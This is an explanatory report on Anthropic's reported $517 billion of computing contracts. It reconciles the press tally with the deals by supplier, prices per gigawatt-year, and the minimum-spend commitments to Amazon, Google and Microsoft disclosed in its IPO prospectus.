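# Anthropic's $517 billion of computing contracts: what was counted, who finances it and what it shows about AI spending

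## What was reported in September 2026, and how AI companies buy computing power

Anthropic is an artificial intelligence company in San Francisco that makes Claude, a family of AI models. People use Claude as a chat assistant and a programming tool, and other companies build it into products they sell. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and his sister Daniela Amodei, the president, founded Anthropic in 2021 with five others. Dario was previously a vice-president of research at OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) defines that purpose as developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly, for humanity's long-term benefit.

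Training and running such models takes a great deal of compute, meaning chips, the buildings that house them and the electricity that powers them. Anthropic gets most of its compute from other companies. On 6 September 2026, the technology news site The Information reported in *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months* that Anthropic had signed agreements worth up to $517 billion since October 2025. They covered at least 14.8 gigawatts of capacity, which the company could draw on over several years. (A gigawatt is a billion watts of electrical power, the unit the industry uses for the size of data centres.) ServerNews' *За 11 месяцев Anthropic заключила соглашения на сумму $517 млрд* (2026), a Russian-language summary published on 8 September, also includes an anonymous source's estimate that Anthropic had reserved another 1 to 2 gigawatts before October 2025.

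### Where the number came from

Reporters compiled the $517 billion figure from public statements and earlier reporting, according to Michael Parekh (2026) in *AI*, a newsletter article that compares Anthropic's deals with OpenAI's. Anthropic did not publish the figure itself. It announced on 1 June that it had confidentially sent US regulators a draft prospectus, the document a company must file before it sells shares to the public (Anthropic, 2026). Because the draft was confidential, outsiders in early September had no company accounts to check the total against.

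The figures behind the $517 billion total were not equally reliable. Some came from press releases and suppliers' filings, and others came from leaks. One leaked figure, for a $200 billion agreement with Google, made up nearly two-fifths of the total. Idaho Business Review's *Anthropic commits to $200B Google cloud deal with chip capacity* (2026), a Reuters story from May, attributes that amount to The Information and notes that Reuters could not immediately verify it. To a fair extent, The Information was adding up figures from its own exclusive reports. That is no reason to think the total is wrong, but other websites repeating it do not independently confirm it.

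The words "up to" and "at least" also matter, and the ServerNews headline left out both. "Up to" means that the sum counts contracts at their full value. In May, for instance, Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, or as much as $45 billion, but Parekh reports that either side could cancel on ninety days' notice, a period in which payments would come to about $3.75 billion. "At least" means that the total could be higher, because The Information acknowledged that Anthropic might have deals nobody had reported.

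### Why Anthropic was short of compute

The purchases followed a surge in demand that, The Information reports, surprised Anthropic. The demand came from Claude Code, which writes, runs and corrects software with little supervision, and Cowork, which does comparable work on documents and files for people who do not program. Both are agents, which means they take a step, check the result and choose the next step until the job is finished. A chatbot may need only one response from the model to answer a question, but an agent can need hundreds to finish a programming job, and for each one the model processes a growing record of the work so far.

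In April Anthropic (2026) announced that its run-rate revenue (roughly, the latest month's revenue multiplied by twelve) had passed $30 billion, up from about $9 billion at the end of 2025. It admitted in the same statement that growth in consumer use had made Claude slower and less reliable at peak hours. Amodei explained why at a developer conference in May. "We tried to plan very well for a world of 10x growth per year," he said, according to VentureBeat, but in the first quarter revenue and usage had grown 80-fold on an annualised basis. This means that they roughly tripled in three months, because an annualised figure assumes that the quarter's growth repeats four times (3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81). A company planning for tenfold annual growth would have expected a rise of about 78% in that time. Amodei called the pace "too hard to handle", and Fortune (2026) linked it to Anthropic's decision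 to rent computing power from Elon Musk, a direct rival.

Such a shortfall is hard to fix quickly, because a large data centre usually takes a couple of years to build. In the meantime, a company can only rent capacity that someone else has already built or is about to finish.

Anthropic's earlier plans were much smaller. Around the end of 2025 it told investors that it would spend about $180 billion on renting servers through 2029. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Set to Pay Cloud Partners $80 Billion Through 2029* (2026), summarising The Information's 18 February account of that forecast, says at least $80 billion would go to Amazon, Google and Microsoft for running Claude. Ben's Bites' *Anthropic expects to pay Amazon, Google, and Microsoft $80B+ total* lists a further $100 billion for training. The Decoder puts the budget slightly higher, at roughly $200 billion across the same three companies by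 2029.

Parekh points out that the September tally is nearly three times the $180 billion plan, over a longer period. The comparison exaggerates the increase because the plan was a forecast of spending up to 2029, whereas the tally counts the face value of contracts, some of which run for ten or twenty years. The two also overlap, because the tally starts in October 2025 and includes deals Anthropic had already signed when it made the forecast, such as a November commitment to spend at least $30 billion with Microsoft. Still, Anthropic did change course. Semafor's *Anthropic increases spending on computing, chips* (2026) describes a company that had been "relatively parsimonious" compared with the largest cloud providers and was perhaps now feeling constrained.

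### What the compute is for

A model like Claude consists of a very large set of numbers called parameters. Engineers train it on text split into small fragments called tokens. The model predicts the next token, then a program measures the error and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce it. This process repeats over trillions of tokens. Many thousands of chips share the work and constantly exchange results, so they need very fast connections and usually sit close together.

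Inference, which means running the finished model, leaves the parameters unchanged and takes roughly two operations per parameter in use to produce each token. A model that uses 100 billion parameters at a time therefore needs about 200 trillion operations for an answer of 1,000 tokens. Training takes about three times as many operations per token, but the developer pays for a training run once, while the cost of inference rises with every customer and every task. This is why agents put so much strain on Anthropic's supply of computing power.

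Ordinary processors are too slow for this work. Anthropic uses GPUs, which Nvidia and AMD design; TPUs, which Google designs with the chip company Broadcom; and Trainium, Amazon's own chip. Most software runs better on one of these families than on the others. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Anthropic spent years on software that assigns each job to a suitable chip. This software gives the company more sellers to choose from in a shortage.

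The industry measures computing capacity in gigawatts partly because chips vary so much. A hundred thousand chips of one make may do several times the work of a hundred thousand of another. Power is also often the scarcest input, and a site can hold only as many chips as it can power and cool. But the gigawatt is a crude measure of computing, because newer chips do more work per watt. A site that opens in 2029 should get more computing out of each gigawatt than one that opened in 2026.

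According to Parekh, one gigawatt is enough to run a city the size of San Francisco. Better Data Center Project's *How AI is powered* (2026) equates 177 gigawatts of planned gas-fired capacity with the needs of 65% of American homes. At that ratio, 14.8 gigawatts would supply a little over 5% of homes.

Parekh puts the cost of building a gigawatt of AI data centre at $50 billion or more. Most of the money goes on chips. The Energy Mag's *Anthropic Secures 460 MW at Nscale Campus in $45 Billion Deal* (2026) gives a projected cost of about $71 billion for a campus in West Virginia and its own power plant, including $47 billion for semiconductors. Chips lose value much faster than buildings, so it matters a lot who owns them.

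### Four ways to get it

| Method | Who owns the chips | Who owns the building | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy cloud service | The cloud provider | The cloud provider or its landlord | Anthropic's use of Microsoft Azure |
| Rent chips from a neocloud | The neocloud | The neocloud or its landlord | Anthropic's contracts with Lambda and Nscale |
| Lease chips and a building | A leasing company | A property or data centre company | Anthropic's lease at TeraWulf's Kentucky campus |
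| Own everything | The AI company | The AI company | Google's data centres for its own models |

Cloud service is the simplest option for the customer. Amazon, Google or Microsoft buys and maintains the machines and sells computing along with storage, networking and other services. A neocloud is a newer, more specialized company that mainly rents out AI chips, by the hour or, for a customer as large as Anthropic, in whole clusters for years at a time.

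With leasing, an AI company can get chips and data center capacity separately. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, which pieces together the filings of Anthropic's suppliers, describes an example of each. A company set up to hold the equipment bought Google's chips, borrowed about $35 billion and leases the chips to Anthropic. The former bitcoin miner TeraWulf has signed a twenty-year lease with Anthropic for about 401 megawatts (0.4 gigawatts) of capacity in Kentucky, which it will hand over during 2027 and 2028.

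Anthropic calls its leasing programme Anthropic Direct. It expects the programme to take a growing share of its compute spending and to bring long-term economic advantages, Forlini reports. Leasing would also make Anthropic less dependent on Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which supply it, compete with it, own stakes in it and buy its products. But an AI company that leases or owns its equipment has more to lose if demand falls or if better chips arrive early.

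Press accounts blur these categories. For example, Parekh presents Anthropic's $50 billion arrangement with the data centre company Fluidstack as Anthropic building its own data centres, while ServerNews lists it among deals with cloud providers. In coverage of Anthropic, "its own data centres" generally means buildings that someone else owns.

### What the contracts oblige a buyer to pay

Four terms recur in these agreements.

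A *minimum-spend commitment* is a promise to buy at least a stated amount over a period and to pay any shortfall. For example, if a restaurant's private room has a $2,000 minimum and the party spends $1,500, the host still owes $500.

Under a *take-or-pay* contract, the buyer pays for a set amount of capacity even if it doesn't use all of it.

A *purchase commitment* is a contractual duty to buy goods or services in the future. Someone who signs a contract in January for a kitchen to be fitted in June has one. A company discloses its purchase commitments in the notes to its accounts. They do not count as debt on its balance sheet because the seller has not delivered anything yet.

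A *lease* gives the tenant the use of a particular asset for a period in return for rent. Once the owner hands over the asset, US accounting rules require the tenant to record the future rent as a liability. Until then, the lease has "not yet commenced", and it too appears only in the notes.

These terms overlap because minimum spend and take-or-pay describe what the buyer owes, while purchase commitment and lease are accounting categories for reporting it. For example, a minimum-spend promise to Amazon would normally appear as a purchase commitment. Contracts of all these kinds can bind Anthropic for years, but its customers have made no matching promise. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, warns that a slowdown in demand would put heavy pressure on Anthropic's margins.

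### After September

The $517 billion tally was soon out of date. At the end of September, Reuters saw Anthropic's confidential draft prospectus. According to KSL's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals* (2026), Anthropic expected in the draft to spend at least $518 billion over a decade with six partners. The two totals are not directly comparable, because The Information had counted more than six suppliers. Anthropic made its prospectus public on 26 October. Two days later, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) read the prospectus as showing roughly $800 billion in compute commitments, and an amended version in November put total commitments at $900.9 billion. The shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November, after an offering that raised $81.3 billion, a record according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*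 (2026).

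## Which deals make up the $517 billion

Thirteen companies agreed to supply Anthropic with compute between October 2025 and early September 2026, according to company announcements, suppliers' filings and press reports. Seven of them account for about $505 billion of the $517 billion. The remaining $12 billion is harder to attribute to particular companies, and some deals seem to be missing from the total.

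### How the total grew

The first deal was with Google. On 23 October 2025, Anthropic announced in *Expanding our use of Google Cloud TPUs and Services* that it planned to use up to one million of Google's TPU chips. It valued the expansion at "tens of billions of dollars" and expected well over a gigawatt of capacity to come online in 2026.

On 12 November, Anthropic (2025) announced a $50 billion data centre programme with Fluidstack in Texas and New York, with more sites to come. Six days later, in a joint announcement with Microsoft and Nvidia, Anthropic (2025) committed to buy $30 billion of computing on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. The two deals brought the total to $80 billion, excluding the unspecified tens of billions in the Google deal.

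None of the deals with a known date falls between December and March. In April 2026, Anthropic took on about $300 billion of commitments in two weeks. On April 6, Anthropic (2026) announced "multiple gigawatts" of further TPU capacity from Google and Broadcom, to arrive from 2027, without giving a price. On April 20, Anthropic committed more than $100 billion over ten years to Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud business, for up to 5 gigawatts of capacity. Amazon published the same figures.

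On 5 May, The Information put the price of the Google deal at $200 billion over five years. The Decoder ties that sum to 5 gigawatts of capacity. The main published prices added up to $180 billion at the end of April and $380 billion a week later, so much of the apparent growth in Anthropic's commitments that spring came from a leak about a contract it had already announced.

SpaceX's contract added as much as $45 billion in May. It covers about 325,000 Nvidia GPUs at two sites, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* (2026), an investment analysis that uses no press reports. In August, two neoclouds, Lambda and Nscale, added $80 billion. Parekh gives only that combined sum, but ServerNews puts Nscale's share at $45 billion, which leaves about $35 billion for Lambda. These deals brought the running total to $505 billion, of which April's two big deals made up 59%.

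Anthropic also made smaller deals. Forkast reports a $10 billion, six-year agreement with Volta Infra for 133 megawatts of hydroelectric-powered capacity in Norway, equipped with Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips. ServerNews lists a $9.1 billion deal with Riot Platforms for 191 megawatts. It also names Akamai and AMD but doesn't give a price for either.

| Date | Partner | Dollars | Capacity | Term | Who gave the price |
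|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 Oct 2025 | Google | Tens of billions | Well over 1 GW | — | Anthropic |
| 12 Nov 2025 | Fluidstack | $50 billion | — | — | Anthropic |
| 18 Nov 2025 | Microsoft | $30 billion | Up to 1 GW | — | Anthropic |
| 6 Apr 2026 | Google, with Broadcom | About $200 billion | 5 GW | 5 years | Press |
| 20 Apr 2026 | Amazon | More than $100 billion | Up to 5 GW | 10 years | Anthropic and Amazon |
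| Spring 2026 | CoreWeave | $6.8 billion | — | Several years | Press |
| May 2026 | SpaceX | Up to $45 billion | About 325,000 GPUs | To May 2029 | SpaceX |
| July 2026 | TeraWulf | — | 0.401 GW | 20 years | — |
| Summer 2026 | AMD | — | — | — | — |
| Aug 2026 | Volta Infra | $10 billion | 0.133 GW | 6 years | Volta; the press named Anthropic |
| Aug 2026 | Riot Platforms | $9.1 billion | 0.191 GW | — | Press |
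| Aug 2026 | Nscale | $45 billion | 0.46 GW | 6 years | Press |
| Aug 2026 | Lambda | About $35 billion | — | 6 years | Press, by subtraction |
| By Sept 2026 | Akamai | — | — | — | — |

### Checking the dollars

The seven largest suppliers with a price add up as follows:

Google 200 + Amazon 100 + Lambda and Nscale 80 + Fluidstack 50 + SpaceX 45 + Microsoft 30 = $505 billion

AllMind published its analysis on the same day The Information published its total, and its figure was less than half as large. Using only filings and company statements, AllMind counted a little over $180 billion in Anthropic's own announcements, and about $225 billion after adding the SpaceX contract at full term. The $280 billion difference between $225 billion and $505 billion equals Google's $200 billion plus the $80 billion for Lambda and Nscale. So in early September, about 54% of the tally came from contracts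 whose prices AllMind had not found in any filing or company statement.

Most of that is the Google figure, which comes from a single unnamed person. Google's disclosed backlog, the revenue that cloud customers have promised by contract but Google has not yet earned, offers some indirect support. According to The Decoder, the backlog roughly doubled in the first quarter of 2026, to over $460 billion. An increase of around $230 billion is large enough to include a $200 billion contract. But the quarter ended on 31 March, six days before the companies announced their agreement, so the increase supports the figure only if they had signed by then.

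Three deals in the table are small enough to fit within the missing $12 billion: Volta Infra at $10 billion, Riot at $9.1 billion and CoreWeave at $6.8 billion. At most one of them can be part of it, since any two total at least $15.9 billion, and any one would leave about $2 billion to $5 billion unaccounted for.

Riot looks the most likely. The Information tagged its article with Riot's name and not with Volta's or CoreWeave's, but this is weak evidence because it did not tag Amazon either. Volta is a less obvious choice because, as AllMind notes, its press release and a filing by its partner Bitdeer describe the customer only as "an AI Lab". Cape Fear Advisors found that the CoreWeave deal appears in a company press release but in none of CoreWeave's filings with the US securities regulator. Including Riot brings the sum to $514.1 billion. Rounding could easily explain the remaining $2.9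 billion, since the Google price is approximate and the Amazon price is a minimum.

Three deals are each too big for the gap, so none of them can be in the $517 billion at full value unless another entry is smaller than reported. Google's October 2025 expansion was worth tens of billions of dollars, so at least $20 billion. AMD's agreement had no public price in September, but KSL reports that Anthropic's draft prospectus put it above $20 billion. TeraWulf's lease is for about twice as much capacity as Riot's, and at Riot's price per megawatt it would cost roughly $19 billion. The Information could probably add up only the deals that had a price, in which case the total leaves out several contracts.

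ServerNews also mentions more than a dozen letters of intent between Anthropic and American developers to lease data centres. A letter of intent usually does not oblige either party to sign a lease, so these probably belong outside the total. Any that became leases after August would raise the total.

### Google and Broadcom: one deal or two?

The April agreement involves Anthropic, Google and Broadcom, so the same capacity is easy to count twice. Google Cloud (2026) announced that the new capacity would come partly through its cloud services and partly as Google-built TPUs supplied by Broadcom. In a filing with the US securities regulator, Broadcom said its part was about 3.5 of the "multiple gigawatts" that Anthropic had committed to. If that total is the 5 gigawatts in the press reports, about 1.5 gigawatts would come through Google's cloud.

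It is less clear whether the money overlaps in the same way. In addition to $200 billion for Google, Semafor lists $63 billion that Anthropic agreed to pay Broadcom by 2027. Adding that to the $505 billion would give $568 billion, which is more than the $517 billion total, so The Information cannot have counted the Broadcom money separately unless it cut something else.

Anthropic's debt-financed lease on Google's chips raises the same problem. The lease covers more than a gigawatt of TPU systems for five years, and the research group Epoch AI puts the debt at $34.5 billion. Anthropic's rent has to repay that debt, so the lease is too large to fit into a $12 billion gap. It must be either part of the $200 billion or missing from the tally.

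The draft prospectus that Reuters saw at the end of September did not match the $200 billion reported in the press. It listed at least $111.1 billion for Google and, separately, about $161.2 billion in equipment leases related to Broadcom, according to KSL. Together these make $272.3 billion. The leaked figure may have covered one part of the arrangement and some of the other, or an earlier version of both.

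Fluidstack's $50 billion could also overlap with other entries. In its announcement, Anthropic named two states and promised more sites, so a building it leases elsewhere might belong to the same programme.

### Checking the gigawatts

The capacity figures are easier to check because Parekh and ServerNews both give a subtotal of 11 gigawatts for Amazon and Google. Amazon's 5 gigawatts and Google's 5 account for 10 of these. The October 2025 expansion probably accounts for the rest, although Anthropic expected well over 1 gigawatt from it, so The Information may have rounded down. The Information evidently treated Broadcom's 3.5 gigawatts as part of Google's capacity, since counting them separately would have raised the subtotal to about 14.5.

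Microsoft's gigawatt brings the total to 12 gigawatts. Nscale, TeraWulf, Riot and Volta together add just under 1.2, bringing it to about 13.2. That leaves 1.6 gigawatts for Fluidstack, SpaceX, Lambda, CoreWeave, AMD and Akamai.

Rough estimates for three of those are enough to use it up:

- Fluidstack's $50 billion would build about 1 gigawatt at the cost Parekh gives for a complete AI data centre.
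- SpaceX's 325,000 GPUs would draw about 0.5 gigawatts, assuming 1.5 kilowatts for each one with its share of cooling and networking.
- Lambda's $35 billion would rent nearly 0.4 gigawatts at Nscale's price.

These bring the total to about 15 gigawatts, slightly more than the reported 14.8, without counting CoreWeave, AMD or Akamai. That is a good match for such rough estimates, and it is consistent with The Information's wording of "at least".

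However, at least one large deal appears to count towards the capacity but not the cost. The 11-gigawatt subtotal seems to include the October 2025 expansion, but adding that deal's tens of billions of dollars to the other contracts would exceed $517 billion. The $200 billion agreement cannot include that cost, because the agreement starts in 2027 and the October capacity was due in 2026.

Much of the capacity also has no known location. Better Data Center Project, which mapped Anthropic's suppliers to estimate their emissions, could match only 5.9 to 9.6 of the roughly 15 gigawatts to specific data centre sites. For the rest, outsiders have only the suppliers' promises and can't check them against a building.

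### What a gigawatt costs per year

Anthropic's contracts run from three to twenty years, so comparing their prices per gigawatt is misleading. Riot's lease works out at about $48 billion per gigawatt and Google's deal at $40 billion, even though Riot is leasing out a building and Google is supplying the chips as well. Riot's figure is higher because its lease probably lasts four times as long.

A fairer unit is the gigawatt-year, or one gigawatt of capacity for one year. The price per gigawatt-year is the contract's value divided by its capacity in gigawatts and its length in years. For Nscale, The Energy Mag reports 460 megawatts for $45 billion, and Parekh gives a term of six years. The price is therefore $45 billion ÷ 0.46 gigawatts ÷ 6 years, or about $16 billion per gigawatt-year. Parekh gives "at least 460 megawatts" for Nscale and Lambda together, the same figure The Energy Mag reports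 for Nscale alone, so it probably leaves out Lambda's capacity, which is unpublished.

| Deal | Dollars | Capacity | Years | Price per gigawatt-year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nscale | $45 billion | 0.46 GW | 6 | $16.3 billion |
| Volta Infra | $10 billion | 0.133 GW | 6 | $12.5 billion |
| Google | $200 billion | 5 GW | 5 | $8.0 billion |
| Riot Platforms | $9.1 billion | 0.191 GW | 20 (assumed) | $2.4 billion |
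| Amazon | $100 billion | 5 GW | 10 | $2.0 billion |

Nscale's price is eight times Amazon's, mostly because the reported figures measure different things. Amazon may well be cheaper, since it designs its own chips and does not pay Nvidia's margins, but that would not explain an eightfold difference.

In the simplest case, Anthropic rents a building with power and cooling from Riot and has to get the chips elsewhere. Epoch AI's account of the TPU lease allows a rough estimate of what chips add. Debt of $34.5 billion, spread over five years and roughly one gigawatt, comes to about $7 billion per gigawatt-year before interest. Chips and building together would then cost about $9 billion per gigawatt-year, before electricity, interest, staff and the supplier's profit. By that standard, the Nscale and Volta figures look like real prices for a full service using Nvidia hardware.

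Amazon's $2 billion, however, cannot be a price for working computers, because it is less than Riot charges for the building alone. Anthropic committed to spend *more than* $100 billion and secured *up to* 5 gigawatts. Dividing the least it might pay by the most it might receive gives a number far below any price it will actually pay.

Spread over ten years, the guaranteed $100 billion would pay for about 1.25 gigawatts of capacity at Google's apparent rate, or 0.6 gigawatts at Nscale's. Anthropic expected to have nearly 1 gigawatt of Amazon's Trainium chips running by the end of 2026. So the guaranteed spending would cover roughly the first gigawatt, and Anthropic would have to pay extra for most of the other four.

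Google's $8 billion is also too low to be a full price if chips and a building alone cost about $9 billion. This may be because the calculation assumes that Anthropic has all 5 gigawatts from the first day, whereas Google and Broadcom will only begin to deliver them in 2027. If the capacity arrived at an even pace over the five years, Anthropic would have 2.5 gigawatts on average and would pay $16 billion per gigawatt-year, almost the same as at Nscale. The even pace is only an assumption, but later delivery could explain the whole gap between the two prices.

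Microsoft is missing from the table because the $30 billion and the gigawatt in its deal may not describe the same capacity. Parekh treats the deal as $30 billion for about a gigawatt. But Anthropic said it would buy $30 billion of Azure capacity and also contract for "additional compute capacity up to one gigawatt", which suggests that the gigawatt comes on top of what the $30 billion buys. Prices support this reading. KSL reports that the Microsoft commitment runs from November 2026 to May 2033, and over those six and a half years $30 billion would rent only about 0.3 gigawatts of Nvidia machines at Nscale's rate.

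### Dividing $517 billion by 14.8 gigawatts

The division gives about $35 billion per gigawatt. This can't be compared with the $50 billion or more that Parekh quotes for building a gigawatt, so it doesn't show that Anthropic got a bargain. The $35 billion covers no stated period, and it averages a three-year rental of GPUs with long leases on empty buildings. Some of the gigawatts, such as those in the October 2025 expansion, have no dollar amount attached. The result also depends heavily on the Amazon contract, without which it would be about $43 billion.

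For the same reasons, the $35 billion figure doesn't show how much Anthropic pays for computing in a given year, or whether it negotiated better prices than a rival whose contracts have different lengths. Working that out would require payment schedules and delivery dates for each contract.

At $50 billion per gigawatt, 14.8 gigawatts would cost about $740 billion to build, excluding electricity. Suppliers would not spend that much to collect $517 billion, so they must expect Anthropic to spend well above its minimums, or expect to find other customers for capacity it does not take up or gives back when its contracts end.

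The "up to" in The Information's total is therefore accurate for SpaceX's contract, which can be cancelled, but not for Amazon's, under which Anthropic would pay at least $100 billion. Even at Google's apparent rate of $8 billion per gigawatt-year, using all 5 gigawatts for the full ten years would bring the Amazon bill alone to $400 billion.

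## Minimum-spend contracts with Amazon, Google and Microsoft

Contracts with Google, Amazon and Microsoft make up about $330 billion of the tally, or nearly two-thirds. Anthropic gave different figures in its prospectus, where it said it owes the three companies at least $276.2 billion and must pay that amount even if it needs much less computing than it expected.

### How a spending minimum works

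A cloud company normally charges customers for what they use, and a minimum matters only when those bills are below it. "If our actual spend falls short, we must pay Google the difference," Anthropic wrote in its September draft prospectus, according to KSL, and similar terms apply to Amazon. The industry calls such a payment a true-up.

Amazon's minimum is $110 billion over ten years, or $11 billion a year on average. Suppose the minimum applied to each year separately, and demand for Claude fell so that Anthropic used only $8 billion of Amazon's services in one year. Amazon would also bill it for the missing $3 billion, so Anthropic would pay $11 billion in total, 37.5% above the agreed price for the computing it used. In a year when it used $13 billion, the minimum would not affect its bill.

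The totals in the prospectus cover the whole term of each contract. If the supplier charged for a shortfall only at the end of the term, high spending in one year could offset low spending in another, so a single weak year would do less harm than in the example. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026), a newsletter article on the first public version of the prospectus, adds that the shortfall payments are subject to adjustments and exceptions.

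Anthropic has good reason to accept such terms, because computing costs more without them. In the third quarter of 2026 it bought $5.0 billion of compute under short-term commitments, at prices it described as significantly higher than those in its multi-year contracts. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic named this as one of two main causes of that quarter's loss. The cloud company has to pay for buildings and chips before it can earn anything from them, and a guaranteed customer makes that investment safer.

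According to Kahn, Anthropic has been trying to move its own large customers to similar multi-year contracts, offering cheaper tokens in exchange for fixed minimums. But about 80% of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay according to use.

### What Anthropic owes the three companies

The minimums rose while Anthropic was preparing to list its shares. The table compares figures from three versions of the IPO filing: the draft Reuters saw in September, as reported by KSL; the 26 October version, as reported by Zinner; and the 2 November amendment, as reported by Sean (2026) in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*.

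| Supplier | September draft | 26 October | 2 November | Period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | $111.1 billion | $114.5 billion | $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 |
| Amazon | $110.0 billion | $110.0 billion | $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 |
| Microsoft | $31.4 billion | $44.9 billion | $44.9 billion | November 2026 to mid-2033 |
| Total | $252.5 billion | $269.4 billion | $276.2 billion | |

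Anthropic can end any of these contracts if the supplier commits a material breach, meaning a serious failure to do what it promised, and does not fix it. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026) found the same terms in the amendment of 10 November. Only the Microsoft contract also allows termination for capacity that arrives late or not at all. A fall in demand for Claude does not release Anthropic from any of the three.

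How much the minimums matter depends on how much computing Anthropic would buy anyway. Spread evenly over each contract, they come to about $34 billion a year, by Sean's arithmetic. Anthropic's compute and infrastructure cost $9.9 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or roughly $39 billion at a yearly rate. That is more than the average minimum, but about half of the quarter's cost, $5.0 billion, was for short-term compute. The rest amounts to at most about $19 billion a year under long contracts of every kind. If most of the short-term compute came from other suppliers, such as SpaceX, Anthropic's spending with the three clouds would have to grow by at least three-quarters to reach the average minimum.

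That is not a demanding target for a company whose compute bill rose by 77% in one quarter. The suppliers will also deliver the capacity in stages, so the early years should cost less than the average. Anthropic would lose money on the minimums if its growth stopped soon or demand fell sharply later.

### Amazon

The Amazon contract is the longest of the three. The companies had announced it as "more than $100 billion", and the prospectus gives the minimum as $110.0 billion. That minimum equals about 19% of the roughly $578 billion that customers had contracted to spend with Amazon's cloud business at the end of September, according to Sean.

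Most of the announcement was about chips that Amazon designs. Anthropic committed to Trainium2 through Trainium4, with an option to buy later generations. Amazon said the deal also covers tens of millions of cores of Graviton, its general-purpose processor. Such processors can run the software around a model, including the programs that an agent writes and tests.

Anthropic was already a very large user of Trainium. Project Rainier, a group of linked Amazon data centres that trains and runs Claude, started with nearly half a million Trainium2 chips. By April Anthropic was using more than a million. Its engineers are in contact almost every day with Annapurna Labs, Amazon's chip design unit, which uses what they learn from training Claude to design later chips.

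This gives Anthropic some influence over the hardware it has promised to pay for, which it needs because ten years is a long time in chip design. Trainium4 was not yet available when Anthropic signed, and nobody can know how Amazon's chips of 2034 will compare with Nvidia's or Google's. The option on later generations lets Anthropic move to newer Amazon chips, but Anthropic would still owe Amazon the money if Amazon as a whole fell behind its rivals.

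### Google

Anthropic calls Amazon its primary cloud provider and training partner, but its minimum spending commitment to Google is larger and covers a shorter period. The Google commitment averages about $16.5 billion a year, compared with $11.0 billion for Amazon.

Anthropic announced two TPU deals with Google, the October 2025 expansion and the April 2026 agreement, which also involves Broadcom. In a funding announcement on 28 May, Anthropic (2026) confirmed press reports that the April agreement covers five gigawatts.

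According to Sean, Anthropic signed the cloud contract with Google in March 2026 and amended it several times up to October, which would explain why the minimum kept rising. The March date also means Google could have included the contract in its 31 March backlog, although the public did not hear of the deal until a week later.

Anthropic's spending counts towards the Google minimum from April 2026, but the first chips from the April agreement do not arrive until 2027. The minimum therefore probably also covers some capacity from the October 2025 expansion.

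### Why the press figure for Google was $200 billion

The Information reported a figure of $200 billion, which is $79 billion more than the highest minimum in the prospectus, $121.3 billion. Much of the difference probably comes from the way Anthropic gets its TPUs. It buys some as a cloud service from Google, and those payments count towards the $121.3 billion. It leases others as equipment under separate contracts related to Broadcom, and accounts for them separately. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) describes a lease under which an Anthropic subsidiary owes quarterly fees to Broadcom, not Google. A person who described the whole TPU arrangement to a reporter as "the Google deal" would have given a higher figure than the one for the cloud contract alone.

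Two details support this explanation. Broadcom's share of the April agreement was about 3.5 of the 5 gigawatts, so a large part of the hardware cost could fall outside Google's cloud bill. The leaked figure also covered five years, which matches the length of the TPU lease that Epoch AI described, while the cloud contract runs for more than seven.

The sums still do not match, because the cloud minimum and the Broadcom-related leases total far more than $200 billion. The leak may have left out part of the leases, or it may have been an estimate of what Anthropic would actually spend, which could be well above the minimum. Zinner notes that the prospectus does not establish whether the two figures cover the same agreements, and he does not treat the newer one as a correction.

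Anthropic has also agreed to buy more TPU capacity from Google and other suppliers for delivery between 2028 and 2031. It expects this to cost $125 billion to $150 billion, depending on prices and how much capacity the suppliers deliver. The $121.3 billion does not include any of this spending.

### Microsoft

Microsoft's contract is the smallest of the three and changed the most. The minimum was $31.4 billion in the September draft, close to the $30 billion the companies had announced. Four weeks later it was $44.9 billion, an increase of 43%.

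In the original announcement, Anthropic also planned to contract for up to another gigawatt on Nvidia's Grace Blackwell and Vera Rubin systems. It may since have signed up for part of that, but it is unlikely to have taken all of it. At the price Nscale charges for Nvidia machines, a full gigawatt would cost more than $100 billion over the six and a half years of the Microsoft contract, and $44.9 billion would pay for about 0.4 gigawatts.

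The cancellation terms also look different in the later versions. Anthropic wrote in the September draft that it could cancel only for a material breach that Microsoft failed to fix. According to the public prospectus, it can also cancel individual tranches, or blocks of capacity, that Microsoft has not delivered. The companies may have added this right when they enlarged the contract, or Reuters may have left it out of its short news story about the draft.

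Anthropic could get the chance to use the clause. Sean reports that Microsoft told investors in late October that some of the GPU capacity it rents from other companies was running late, though it is not known whether any of that capacity was meant for Anthropic. Cancelling a late tranche would save Anthropic money but leave it without computing it had planned to use. While computing is scarce, Anthropic would probably wait.

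### Suppliers that are also rivals

Amazon, Google and Microsoft each supply Anthropic with computing, own shares in it, buy its models for their own use, sell those models to other companies, and develop AI models that compete with Claude. According to KSL, Anthropic said in its draft prospectus that these roles give the three companies incentives that "may not be fully aligned" with its own.

The most direct risk is that Anthropic might not get enough capacity in a chip shortage, because all three companies need chips for their own AI products and might serve themselves first. Anthropic also competes with their other large customers for chips. According to GeekWire, Amazon had invested in OpenAI and signed a $100 billion cloud deal with it two months before making a similar deal with Anthropic.

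The suppliers also learn roughly how fast Anthropic expects to grow, because they plan data centres for it years ahead. Forlini reports that Anthropic warned in its prospectus that suppliers could use such knowledge in their own competitive strategies.

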